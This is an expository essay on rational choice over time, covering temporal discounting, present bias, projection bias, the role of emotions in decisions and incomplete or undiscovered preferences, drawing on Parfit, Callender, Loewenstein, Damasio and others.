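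David Brink, whom Greene quotes, defines temporal neutrality as attaching no significance "per se" to when in a life benefits and harms occur. Parfit's discounting is compatible with that definition, because it depends on the weakening connection and not on the date. A neutralist who wants to reject Parfit's discounting must show that the weakening connection does not justify it. The natural answer is that a woman who goes without now is compensated later, since the same person makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit. But if being the same person consists partly in connections that have mostly gone, it is less clear that the later benefit fully compensates her.

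People seem to discount in roughly the way Parfit described. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky told students how much their identity would or would not change when they graduated. Students who were led to expect more change were more impatient in choices about real money. In another experiment, people who felt disconnected from their future selves were impatient even where uncertainty about what they would later want should have made no difference. The effect was on long-run impatience, which the researchers distinguished from present bias. This makes sense, because our identities hardly change overnight. So even if Parfit is right, weakening connections to our future selves cannot excuse someone who makes a plan on Monday and abandons it on Saturday.

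Ahmed thinks that Parfit's argument justifies only a self-defeating kind of discounting, because the psychological links between a person's present and future selves fade at different rates. In a deliberately exaggerated example, Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day, and gives the two kinds of link equal weight. After one day 65% of the links remain, after two days 44.5%, and after three days about 32%. By the second day most of the memories have gone, so the remaining links are mainly traits, which fade more slowly. If she cares about her future in proportion to the links, a one-day delay starting tomorrow reduces a benefit to 68% of its value, but one starting the day after reduces it only to 72%, so her discount rate falls with distance, as a hyperbolic discounter's does.

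Ahmed uses still more extreme numbers to show how this can hurt her. Suppose a one-day delay reduces value to 20% if it starts tomorrow, and to 80% if it starts in two days. On Monday, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She accepts an offer to give up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, because to her the 30 are worth 24 on Wednesday. She now expects 40 and 90. On Tuesday, she accepts an offer to give up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday, because the 40 are now worth only 8 on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day instead of 60. She would accept the first offer even if she foresaw the second. She would know that she was going to accept the second either way, so refusing the first would leave her with 70 and 20, and on Monday she prefers 50 and 50 to that.

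Parfit could not answer that Alice cares less about Thursday, since 50 and 50 is worse than 60 and 60 however she weighs the two days. He might say that Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice are like two people who each act reasonably but leave each other worse off. That would be more convincing if they were twenty years apart. But over twenty years Alice can also change how she discounts, and Ahmed assumes that she doesn't. He shows that nobody could exploit her if she became more patient at the right rate as she got older. He rejects this solution because he cannot see why the length of her past should affect how much she cares about her future. Parfit doesn't hold that it should either, since his view depends only on links between the present self and later ones. So Ahmed has found a real problem for Parfit's position, though probably a small one at the rate people actually change.

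### Callender's argument for a constant rate

Many economists allow people to discount as steeply as they like, provided that the rate is constant. Samuelson did not defend the constant rate as rational and denied that his model had anything to do with welfare. It became a standard of rationality only after Strotz showed that other discount functions can lead people to reverse their plans. Callender thinks the standard is wrong, but he first constructs the best argument for it that he can:

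- A date in itself is an arbitrary thing to care about, so a person's preferences should not depend on the calendar (time invariance).
- If her ranking of two rewards changes as their dates approach, someone could exploit her, so it should not change (time consistency).
- As Halevy proved, these two properties together imply stationarity, so moving both rewards equally should not change their ranking. Given some standard axioms, a person whose preferences are stationary can be represented as an exponential discounter.

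Greene objects to the argument's use of temporal neutrality to defend a constant discount rate. He compares it to defending a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who thinks all taxation is theft. Sidgwick and Rawls thought that distance in time should make no difference, which means a discount rate of zero. If they are right, exponential discounting at 5% a year is as arbitrary as any other kind. If they are wrong and different people may discount at different rates, Greene sees no reason why one person must always use the same rate.

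This seems correct, and it makes the economists' position look like an unstable compromise. Greene suggests that the compromise arose because the early economists disliked discounting, but their successors decided to criticise only inconsistency in what people want, not the wants themselves. Inconsistency over time was then the only fault they could still find with discounting.

### Does anyone need to exploit you?

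Callender has his own objections to both premises. He objects to the time consistency premise that people who can be exploited won't necessarily be. To profit from Alice, a trader must know that she will change her mind and at what prices, and most of us rarely meet such a trader. A hyperbolic curve can also be so close to an exponential one that no reversal occurs in a lifetime.

However, people can lose without a trader taking advantage of them. The naive filmgoer missed the best film of the month because she kept postponing her report. Businesses can also exploit customers without knowing much about any one of them. Ahmed mentions people who buy annual gym memberships and barely use them, though he notes that overconfidence might also explain this.

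*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) contains an even simpler case. At the start of a coffee break, a worker would like to watch one episode of a series and then go back to work. After one episode, she will want a second, and afterwards she will wish she had stopped at one. She foresees all this, and because she prefers watching none to watching two, she watches nothing. Yet before, during and after the break, she would prefer one episode to none, so she ends up worse off by the standards of every one of her selves.

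### People who change their minds for good reasons

Time consistency also seems to require people to go on wanting what they used to want. Callender imagines asking someone why he bought a bright orange car and being told that he preferred it ten years ago. But people's tastes, knowledge and circumstances change. In Janssens, Kramer and Swart's field experiment in Nigeria, 43% of people broke time consistency, but only about half of these also broke stationarity. The others, whose answers on any one day were stationary, tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, so it was probably sensible of them to take the money early.

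A defender of the standard could say that it applies only to a person's deepest preferences. On this view, someone who switches from coffee ice cream to chocolate has always wanted whichever flavour she would enjoy more. Callender answers that we could explain away any reversal this way, so no experiment could show that someone had violated the standard. But he concedes that a constant rate is the right standard for some choices over short periods, such as setting an alarm for work, because you will be much the same person in the morning and will still want your income. He suspects such cases are rare, but they seem common, since most temptations to skip a run or put off revision come within a day or two of the plan.

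Even over a coffee break, we have to decide which preference should count. If we judge the worker's choices only by her preferences, then after the first episode we have to favour watching another, because that is what she now prefers. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* suggests dropping the assumption that preferences are the only standard. If what she really cares about stays the same throughout, her preference for a second episode may misrepresent it, and she has a straightforward reason to stop. This view treats her preference under temptation as a mistake about her own ends, which is plausible for the series but would need more argument for someone whose values have changed.

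### Can we separate time from everything that comes with it?

Callender's main objection to time invariance is that nobody prefers one date to another because of time alone. Waiting makes us older and brings us closer to death. He used to drive a car so faulty that he never filled the tank, because he didn't expect the car to outlast the petrol. He thinks the preferences of an imaginary person for whom waiting involves no ageing, risk or anticipation would tell us little about how we should discount.

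Miller and colleagues agree with him and go further, arguing that deliberation requires memories and other records of the past, which exist only where physical processes run in one direction, and that creatures in such a place also age. They conclude that nobody who makes decisions could have a purely temporal preference. They also found that a small change in how they asked a question could reverse the answers. Most people preferred a disliked meal to be in the past when they rated their agreement with statements, but most put the same meal in the future when they moved a slider between yesterday and tomorrow. The researchers suspect that moving the slider made people feel they might still be able to avoid the meal.

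Greene thinks all this is irrelevant. Suppose you prefer a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is more likely to give you food poisoning. The risk of food poisoning is a bad reason even if you also have another one. Similarly, someone may take the cookie today partly because tomorrow's cookies are less certain and partly because today is sooner. The neutralist objects only to the second reason, and does not need to find anyone who acts on it alone.

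Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, adds that a person can also give a good reason too much weight. Someone who takes a donut today because waiting is unpleasant may be greatly overestimating how unpleasant it will be. He also distinguishes what a person's reasons are from whether we can discover them. We can redescribe circular preferences so that they look transitive, as with the man who counted staying at home as two different options, but the redescription may be false. Likewise, we might always be able to attribute someone's impatience to risk or ageing, even when that isn't the real reason.

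These replies successfully defend neutrality as a standard for one's own reasons, but they are much less help to a psychologist who wants to show that other people are irrational. Greene accepts that researchers cannot currently prove whether, or how, nearness in itself affects anyone's choices. A discount curve measured in an experiment combines the effect of nearness, which neutralists reject as a reason for discounting, with the effects of reasons they accept.

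### When the risk is unknown

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty can produce a falling discount rate in someone who is neutral about time. Suppose a stranger promises a woman a reward, and she knows there is a 20% chance each day that the promise falls through. The chance that it survives is 0.8 after one day, 0.64 after two, and 0.8^t after t days. If she values the reward in proportion to this chance, she discounts exponentially, which means her discount rate is constant. If she doesn't know the daily risk, her rate falls with delay, because the longer a promise survives, the more likely it is that its daily risk is low.

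Now suppose she doesn't know how reliable the stranger is. She thinks it equally likely that his promises fail at a rate of 50% a day or 20% a day, so she averages the two survival chances.

| Days of waiting | Survival if 50% fail daily | Survival if 20% fail daily | Average | Average as a share of the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.445 | 68% |
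| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.319 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 80% |

The averages equal the shares of Alice's links that survived, because the arithmetic is the same. If the stranger is unreliable, his promise will almost certainly have failed within ten days. The distant part of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the possibility that he is reliable, in which case one more day adds little risk. With only two possible rates, the curve resembles a hyperbola. If she thinks any rate is possible, with higher rates exponentially less likely and an average rate of k, the result is exactly the hyperbolic formula, 1 / (1 + k × delay).

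Offered a reward worth 50 today or one worth 70 tomorrow, she takes the 50, because a day's wait reduces the value of the 70 to 45.5 (70 × 0.65). If the same choice is ten days off, she plans to wait for the 70, because the extra day then reduces its value to about 56. A psychologist who asked her both questions today would record the usual sign of present bias.

But she will not necessarily abandon her plan. If both promises are still good on the tenth day, she has evidence that the stranger is reliable. An unreliable one would have had one chance in a thousand of lasting that long, and a reliable one about one in nine, so she can now be 99% sure that he is reliable. The 70 is still worth about 56 to her, so she waits as she intended. Like the woman who came to trust the experimenter once he turned up on Saturday, she has violated stationarity and time invariance but not time consistency.

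Sozou's argument therefore justifies the shape of the curve, but it doesn't justify giving in when a reward gets close. It also doesn't undermine temporal neutrality, because neutralists have always allowed for risk. But it is a reason not to treat every hyperbolic answer in an experiment as irrational. People's attitudes to risk could make their answers even more hyperbolic. Andreoni and Sprenger report in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* that people disproportionately prefer certainty, which favours immediate payments.

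### The marshmallow test

The best-known test of self-control also involves uncertainty. In experiments that Walter Mischel and his colleagues published from 1970, an adult offered a child a larger reward, such as two marshmallows instead of one, for waiting until the adult came back. The child could give up at any time and take the smaller reward. Many children waited at first but then gave up. This looks like a reversal of preference, because a child who has waited ten minutes seems to be closer to the larger reward than when she started.

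A child who starts waiting for a second marshmallow and then gives up may not be irrational, because nobody told the children how long they would have to wait. In 2013 Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argued that this uncertainty often makes it rational to stop waiting. Suppose a child thinks there is an 80% chance that the adult will return after five minutes and a 20% chance that he will be gone for an hour. At first, she expects to wait 16 minutes on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60). If he is not back after six minutes, she concludes that he will be gone for the full hour, so she has 54 minutes left. If a second marshmallow is worth a wait of 20 minutes to her but not 54, she is right to start waiting and right to stop, even though her preferences have not changed.

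Some children who gave up may still not have been calculating sensibly. A child who is sure that the adult will be back in five minutes, and eats the marshmallow after two, can't be excused by doubts about his return. But the test records the same result for her as for a child who has lost confidence in his return, so it is a poor measure of how either of them discounts the future.

The test became famous because children who waited longer tended to do better later in life. Callender notes that later work has cast doubt on this link, since a child's socioeconomic background seems to predict such outcomes better. He also thinks poverty may cause impatience and not just result from it, as the economist Irving Fisher suggested in 1930. Where food, housing and even survival are uncertain, discounting the future along a steep hyperbolic curve may be a person's best policy. Training her to be more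 patient could then make her worse off, unless waiting also became safer.

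## How do emotions pull choice away from considered preference?

The children in Mischel's experiments found it harder to wait when they could see a reward, even if it was the larger one they were waiting for. A photograph of the reward helped them wait longer. Discounting can't explain the difference, because the delay was the same each time. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) suggested that seeing the real sweets made the children crave them, while the photograph reminded them what they would gain by waiting but didn't make them hungrier.

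Such feelings can affect a choice in four ways. Hunger makes a woman in a supermarket want a pie more now than she did after lunch. It may also lead her to fill her freezer with pies, because she overestimates how much she will want them next week. If she is sad about a friend's illness, she may accept a worse deal on her savings to have the money today. And if she feels uneasy about a builder who has offered to mend her roof, her unease may come from something she has noticed about him but not yet put into words.

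Her unease about the builder may bring her choice closer to what she would want if she were fully informed. The full freezer and the bad deal on her savings are departures from her considered preference. The pie she eats on the way home is harder to classify, because eating when hungry is not a mistake. It is a departure only if hunger influences her choice more than she thinks it should.

### When hunger is a reason to eat

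Loewenstein grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, craving, pain, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they change how desirable other things are. He distinguished them from tastes, which change slowly through experience and reflection rather than rising and falling with circumstances. We can also say at once whether someone would be better off without a toothache, but whether she would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question.

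Nothing so far conflicts with having a utility function. Loewenstein wrote a person's total utility as

total = u(x₀, a₀, 0) + u(x₁, a₁, 1) + u(x₂, a₂, 2) + …

where x is what she consumes in each period, a is the level of her hunger, pain and so on in that period, and the last number is the delay. Someone who prefers a pie to an apple when hungry, and an apple to a pie when full, can have a single function of this kind. Eating a pie while hungry is simply a different outcome from eating one while full, and this redescription is one of the plainly reasonable ones.

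Loewenstein distinguished the actual value of a thing, which a person's behaviour implies, from its desired value, which is the value she thinks it would be in her interest to give it. Choice departs from considered preference when the two differ. He proposed that the gap widens as the person's present state, such as sleepiness, gets stronger. A slightly sleepy person may sensibly skip a party to go to bed. When sleepiness is stronger, people struggle with it, and put the alarm clock across the room so that they can't switch it off from bed. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

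Strong states also narrow a person's concerns. An addict on a cocaine binge may stop caring about food, money and family. A hungry person becomes short-sighted about food, but Loewenstein expected hunger to have little effect on her choices between money now and money later, unless she could buy food with it. People in pain or short of sleep tend to become more selfish, which is why interrogators can use sleep deprivation to make prisoners betray their friends.

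He offered this as an alternative to explaining impulsiveness by hyperbolic discounting. Cookie shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls, which makes people want cookies without bringing the cookies any closer in time. His best evidence is a 1984 study in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather avoid it, but most changed their minds once labour began. If steep discounting of nearby pain were the cause, some of them should have changed their minds in the last days or hours before labour, but none did. Women who had given birth before, and so knew the pain, also changed their minds.

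This is good evidence that pain, rather than the approach of a date, changed what the women wanted. It is much less clear which preference was mistaken. Loewenstein thought the women had been "relatively cavalier" about their future pain. If so, the preference they formed while calm was poorly informed, and asking for pain relief corrected it. But a woman who had weighed the pain accurately, and still wanted to avoid anaesthesia because of its side effects, would be giving up a considered preference by asking for it. Either woman would make the same request at the same moment, so the reversal alone doesn't show whether she chose badly.

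### Shopping on an empty stomach

The supermarket shopper's full freezer involves a mistake about the future, which is easier to identify. In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They called this projection bias, and in its simplest form they wrote it as

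predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility in the present state

If α is 0, a person predicts her future tastes correctly. If α is 1, she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

The hungry shopper sees a pie that costs 6, measured in the same units as her enjoyment. It would be worth 10 to her if she ate it now, but she will eat it on a day when she isn't very hungry, and it will then be worth 4. With α = ½, she predicts a value of ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7, so she buys it. When she eats it, she gets 4 for something she paid 6 for, and regrets buying it. She allowed for being less hungry later, but only half as much as she should have.

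A full shopper makes the opposite mistake. If the pie is worth only 4 to her now but will be worth 10 on a hungry evening, she also predicts that it will be worth 7. She therefore doesn't buy it at a price of 8, and on the hungry evening she wishes she had.

These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because many purchases are hard to undo. A garden pool might be worth 10 to its owner on a hot day and 4 on a cool one. If half the days are hot, it is worth 7 a day on average, so nobody should pay 8 a day for it. But on a hot day, a buyer with α = ½ predicts 10 for the hot days and 7 for the cool ones. Her average is 8.5, so she buys. On a cool day she predicts 7 and 4, an average of 5.5, and doesn't buy. If she walks past the shop every day, she will buy the pool on the first hot day, whereas if she wrongly declines to buy on a cool day, she can correct the mistake later. Loewenstein and colleagues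 concluded that people who have repeated chances to buy durable goods will on average buy too many.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, people predicted the direction of a change in preferences better than its size. People who had been given a mug asked an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Each group was then rewarded for accurately guessing the other's price. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39. Each group's guess covered a little over half of the gap between its own price and the other's, so α, the share of the gap that remained, was about 0.45. A second experiment found the same error in people's guesses about themselves. When asked to imagine owning a mug, they predicted a lower selling price than they wanted once they had it.

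### Choosing next week's snack

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports the clearest test of how hunger affects choice. The experimenters offered 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. Half chose their snack just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. In each half, some knew that the snack would arrive after lunch and others that it would arrive in the late afternoon. They could have an apple, a banana or something less healthy, such as crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar.

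A week later the experimenters came back and asked everyone what they would like right now, without mentioning the earlier choice. If someone asked about it, the experimenters said they had kept no record. The table shows how many people in each group of fifty chose an unhealthy snack in advance, and how many of those who had chosen fruit switched when asked again.

| Time of the advance choice | Time of delivery | Unhealthy snack chosen in advance | Fruit choosers who switched a week later |
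|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon (hungry) | Late afternoon (hungry) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 82% |
| After lunch (full) | Late afternoon (hungry) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 82% |
| Late afternoon (hungry) | After lunch (full) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 69% |
| After lunch (full) | After lunch (full) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 62% |

People who expected to be hungry when the snack arrived chose more unhealthy snacks, which is reasonable because a chocolate bar is more satisfying to someone who is hungry. But people who were hungry when they chose also picked more unhealthy snacks, even for delivery after lunch, when they would no longer be hungry. For that delivery time, 44% of the hungry chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of the full. Today's hunger is no reason to want chocolate after lunch next Tuesday, so this difference is a departure from considered preference. People who had just eaten made an error of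 about the same size in the other direction, by not allowing enough for the hunger they would feel in the late afternoon.

The experimenters inferred hunger from the time of day and did not measure it. People are also more tired in the late afternoon, and may usually eat chocolate then. Tiredness could affect next week's choice as hunger does, and the results would then still show projection bias, but about tiredness.

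The choices people made a week later need another explanation. About seven in ten of those who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, and only about one in twenty of the others switched to fruit. *Four days later in Cincinnati* found that patient and impatient changes of mind were equally common in choices about money, but here almost all the changes were towards unhealthy food. People who were hungry on both occasions switched too. They had planned to eat fruit while feeling the same hunger they would feel on the day, so they can't have misjudged it. Present bias explains their switching better. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to stop after one last cigarette, knowing exactly how strong the craving is but leaving the effort of resisting it to a later self.

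### Coats bought in the cold

Purchase records can help show whether projection bias matters outside such experiments. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the buyer was 3.95% more likely, in relative terms, to return the item. Meghan Busse and colleagues, who later studied the same bias in car sales, report this increase as 0.57 percentage points, which implies that buyers normally returned about one item in seven.

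The returns make this convincing. If people ordered on cold days only because the cold reminded them they needed a coat, they should have been at least as likely to keep it as people who ordered on warmer days. Instead, some of them seem to have ordered coats they no longer wanted when the weather changed. The effect is small, but a person deciding whether a coat will be useful all winter should give very little weight to one day's temperature.

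Busse and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than forty million car sales, where the weather on the day strongly affected whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel-drive cars. They could not be certain that projection bias was the cause, because a buyer may simply focus more on a car's folding roof on a sunny day. If that leads her to buy the wrong car, her mistake lies in what she considered rather than in her prediction of what she will want.

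### A mood from somewhere else

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the decision itself arouses it and incidental if it is left over from something else. *The Differential Effects of Anger and Sadness on Intertemporal Choice* uses this distinction. When a patient is deciding whether to have an operation, fear of the operation is integral, while fear left over from last night's horror film is incidental and is not evidence about the surgeon.

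In *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) compared how sad people and people in a neutral mood chose between money now and more money later. To avoid a three-month wait, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the median neutral participant. If a person in a neutral mood would take $60 today instead of waiting, a sad one would take about $40 to $52. In a further experiment, sadness made people more present-biased without making them more impatient in general. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones, so not every unpleasant feeling has this effect.

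Sadness could still be a reason to want the money sooner. Someone who is miserable today may want to buy herself something comforting this afternoon. If the comfort works, her sadness is as good a reason for taking the smaller sum as hunger is for eating. This defence is weaker when the money is large compared with the comfort it can buy, or when the sadness will have passed before she can spend it. And if she would not stand by her choice after learning that a sad film had caused it, then by her own standards the mood should not have influenced her.

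*Does sadness bring myopia* gives some further support for an effect of sadness. It reports an experiment in which sad college students also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, and the effect grew with the size of the reward. The experiment was a new test rather than an exact repetition of Lerner's.

The broader idea that good moods make people patient has less support. FORRT's *Happiness and Time Preference*, an entry in an online record of replication studies, lists one attempt to reproduce a well-known experiment on this idea, a failed 2016 replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues. Together with the result for disgust, this suggests we should not expect a general rule linking how good people feel to how long they will wait. Sadness may have a particular effect, but further exact replications are needed before we can be confident about its size.

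### What happens to people who feel too little

There is a serious case against concluding from these findings that people would choose better if they felt less. Loewenstein himself pointed out that hunger makes animals eat and pain warns them of injury. Children born unable to feel pain need constant watching because they don't notice when they are hurting themselves.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a similar argument about decisions. He described a patient called Elliot, a successful businessman until surgeons removed a brain tumour and, with it, damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and could discuss the likely consequences of different actions. But he felt very little, even about his own misfortunes. He could not organise his working day, lost his job, put his savings into bad ventures and went bankrupt. Damasio concluded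 that we normally rely on "somatic markers", bodily reactions such as a tightening of the stomach that past experience has attached to certain kinds of option. They turn us away from bad options before we have finished reasoning about them.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a card game to test this, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player draws cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 in play money, but the losses among them come to $1,250 in every ten cards. Every card in the other two wins only $50, with losses of $250 in every ten. The sums for ten cards are:

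- High-paying decks: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- Low-paying decks: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players usually start by trying all four decks and gradually move to the low-paying ones. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes behind the forehead and above the eyes, kept drawing from the high-paying decks and lost money.

In a version published in 1997, the experimenters measured how much the players sweated and stopped them at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. The ten healthy players began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say that the decks were risky. Three of the healthy players never worked out how the game was set up but still chose well. The six patients did not sweat before drawing from a bad deck. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept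 choosing them. This looks like strong support for Damasio, because emotion seemed to guide healthy players even when they didn't understand the game, and understanding it was not enough to guide patients who lacked the emotional reaction.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first half of this conclusion in 2004. They suspected that the original questions were too general to bring out what players knew. When they asked healthy players detailed questions about each deck throughout the game, those who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to explain their choices. The sweating could then result from knowing that a deck is dangerous, rather than substitute for that knowledge. Bechara and his colleagues replied that their theory never required the markers to work without awareness. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the most striking claim people had taken from the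 experiment, that the body reacts to a bad deck before the player knows it is bad.

It is also not certain that the patients did badly because they lacked feelings. The high-paying decks look better at first because their large losses come later, so a player has to abandon an early preference to do well. People with this kind of brain damage often find it hard to change a habit that used to be rewarded. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with the same damage then chose about as well as healthy people. This result seriously weakens the task as evidence about emotion. It does not affect the evidence from Elliot's history, but a single patient with brain damage may have lost several abilities at once. The case for somatic markers is therefore weaker than is often claimed, but these findings do not support the opposite view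 that removing people's feelings would improve their decisions.

### When a feeling is right and the judgement is wrong

The philosophical case for emotion is independent of the card game. Davidson thought that anyone who acts intentionally sees something good in what she does, which is part of why akrasia is puzzling. Tappolet's encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that a person can see an action as good through an emotion, without judging it to be good. The woman with the leaking roof might judge that she should hire the builder, whose price is low and whose references are excellent, but turn him down because she feels uneasy. Her unease makes hiring him seem like a bad idea, so we can understand her refusal even though it goes against her judgement.

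In other work, Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions. Fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents a stick as bent. A perception can conflict with a belief, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, and sometimes the belief is the false one. Karen Jones argued in 2003 that emotions can likewise register reasons that a person has not recognised as reasons. The builder may have changed the subject twice when the woman asked about insurance. If she noticed this without thinking about it, her unease was a response to a good reason, which her careful comparison of prices and references left out. The same could be said of Arpaly's Emily, whose restlessness reflected how badly chemistry suited her.

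But feelings are often wrong, and they can persist after people discover this. Loewenstein mentions people with phobias, who usually know that the thing they fear is harmless but still can't act on that knowledge. Unease about a builder may come from his accent or his resemblance to a disliked uncle. The unease would feel the same whatever its source, so a person can't identify the source from the feeling alone.

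Jones thinks a sensible person finds out where her emotions have proved reliable and gives them weight there, rather than trusting every emotion. An experienced nurse who feels alarmed about a patient whose readings are normal has good reason to call a doctor, because she has seen many patients and learned how they fared. Someone choosing a builder for the first time has no such record, so she would do better to treat her unease as a reason to ask more questions, for example about the builder's insurance, than as a reason to refuse.

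This version of the view is persuasive, but it raises a problem for the idea of a considered preference, which is supposed to be both calm and informed. Being calm usually helps a person to be informed, since anger and craving narrow attention. But a calm person may lack information that she would have if she felt more. The pregnant women were calm when they planned to do without anaesthesia, and may have given too little weight to the pain. The woman with the leaking roof might feel nothing about the builder the next morning and hire him. In cases like these, deciding which preference has authority requires asking what the person noticed or missed in each state, rather than which state was calmer.

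Damasio also described a patient with frontal damage who had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. For almost half an hour he calmly listed reasons for and against each one, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, he agreed at once. Although he had plenty of reasons and nothing disturbed his reflection, he had not come to prefer either date.

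## What if people do not know what they prefer?

Many people have felt a milder form of the indecision of Damasio's patient, and "I don't know what I want" can describe at least four conditions. Take a woman with two job offers:

- She may have a settled taste that she has yet to discover. She would love or hate one of the jobs, but will only find out which by doing it.
- She may know all she needs to about both jobs, and still neither prefer one nor rank them equal.
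- She may have no ranking until somebody asks her, and then put one together from whatever the question brings to mind.
- She may have a stable ranking but read it unreliably, so that she gives one answer on Tuesday and another on Thursday.

She hesitates in all four cases, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for whether she has a utility function.

### Tastes a person has yet to discover

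Suppose a worker is choosing between two jobs. Job A is much like her present one, and she knows it is worth 5 to her. Job B is unfamiliar, and she thinks it equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. Its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, so she should take B. Expected utility theory can treat her uncertainty about her own tastes in the same way as uncertainty about external facts, such as the weather.

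Suppose she can try job B before deciding, and the trial will show her what it is worth. She will take B if it is worth 10 and A if B is worth only 2, so before the trial she can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. The trial is therefore worth 1.5 to her. If it gives her the right impression only four times in five, a good impression raises B's expected utility to 8.4, a bad one lowers it to 3.6, and the trial is worth only 0.7. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, it is worth nothing, because she would take B even after a bad impression.

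Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, observed that decision theorists usually let new information change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. They proposed a theory in which she learns about her utilities too. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), they describe exploring one's tastes as an investment that yields information. It can therefore be sensible to start with the option that looks worse. Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs for the next two years and can switch after the first. Job A is worth 6.5 a year to her. Job B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 a year, and she will learn which by working there for a year. Two years of A are worth 13. If she starts with B, she can expect 6 in the first year. She then stays if B is worth 10 and switches to A if it is worth 2, so she can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 6.5 = 8.25 in the second year, for a total of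 14.25.

Shoppers may try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) describes a study by Erdem and Keane of three years of laundry detergent purchases by American households. A model that included this motive fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which people buy whatever seems best at the time.

The economist David Kreps studied a related idea in 1979, using choices between menus. Someone who is sure of her tastes values a menu only as highly as its best option, but someone who is unsure may value it more, as the woman does if she can keep both jobs open until after the trial. Kreps showed that a person chooses between menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes, provided that extra options never make a menu worse and that an option that adds nothing to a small menu adds nothing to a larger one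 containing it. The sophisticated filmgoer, who knew what she would later want, would instead have paid to have fewer options.

The sums for the two jobs assume that 10, 5 and 2 are on the same scale. As Houlding points out, each utility function a person might turn out to have has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so she can't average them until she has made them comparable. One way is to treat "job B and loving it" and "job B and hating it" as separate outcomes. If she thinks job A is exactly as good as a lottery with a ⅜ chance of loving B and a ⅝ chance of hating it, the numbers 10, 5 and 2 fit her preferences, since ⅜ × 10 + ⅝ × 2 = 5. She can usually make this comparison for jobs, but may struggle when her whole outlook would change.

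Cyert and DeGroot also hoped that changing utilities would explain the choices of Allais's subjects. Houlding objects that this explanation works only if people learn something about their tastes just by being offered the lotteries. That seems unlikely, since they already know what money is like.

### Options that a person cannot rank

The student torn between her degree and her uncle's apprenticeship may have no preference left to discover. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that such a person need not be indifferent. Suppose her uncle offers another £500 a year and she is as undecided as before. She prefers the better-paid apprenticeship to the original one. If she had been indifferent between the original apprenticeship and the degree, she would now have to prefer the better-paid apprenticeship to the degree. She doesn't, so she was not indifferent.

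Uncertainty about her tastes alone would not explain this if she were maximising expected utility. If the two options had the same expected utility, any improvement to one of them would make her prefer it. A sceptic can reply that she slightly prefers the degree, by more than £500 a year, and hasn't noticed. We can't rule this out in a particular case, but the sceptic needs a reason to think that people who hesitate like this always have a preference they haven't noticed.

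Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and in 1962 he worked out what can be proved without it. Given the other conditions, we can still find a utility function that assigns a higher number to whatever the student prefers. But we can't infer her preferences from the numbers, because the function may assign different numbers to the degree and the apprenticeship even though she prefers neither.

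Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. They proved that, under suitable versions of the remaining conditions, a person likes one lottery at least as much as another if and only if every function in the set assigns it at least as high an expected utility. The student might need two functions, one giving more weight to learning and the other to earning her own living.

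| | More weight on learning | More weight on earning |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 8 | 3 |
| Apprenticeship | 4 | 6 |
| Apprenticeship with £500 more | 4.1 | 6.3 |

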